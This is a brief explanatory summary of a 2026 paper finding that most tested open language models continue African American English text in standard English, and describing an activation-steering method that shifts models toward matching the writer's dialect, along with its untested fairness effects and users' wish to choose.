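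*LLMs Silently Correct African American English* (2026) tested how models continue a text. After "But I ain't doing no dishes", five of six open models preferred "I'm going to stay in my room" to "Imma stay in my room". The researchers computed the average difference between a model's internal activity on the two dialects, then added it to four of the model's layers. This shifted the models towards matching the writer's dialect about twice as much as the best alternative did, and it needed no retraining. The researchers did not test whether it makes a model judge the writer more fairly. The paper cites research in which Black users wanted to choose when a chatbot uses African American English, so a developer who switched the correction on for everyone who writes in the dialect would take that choice away.
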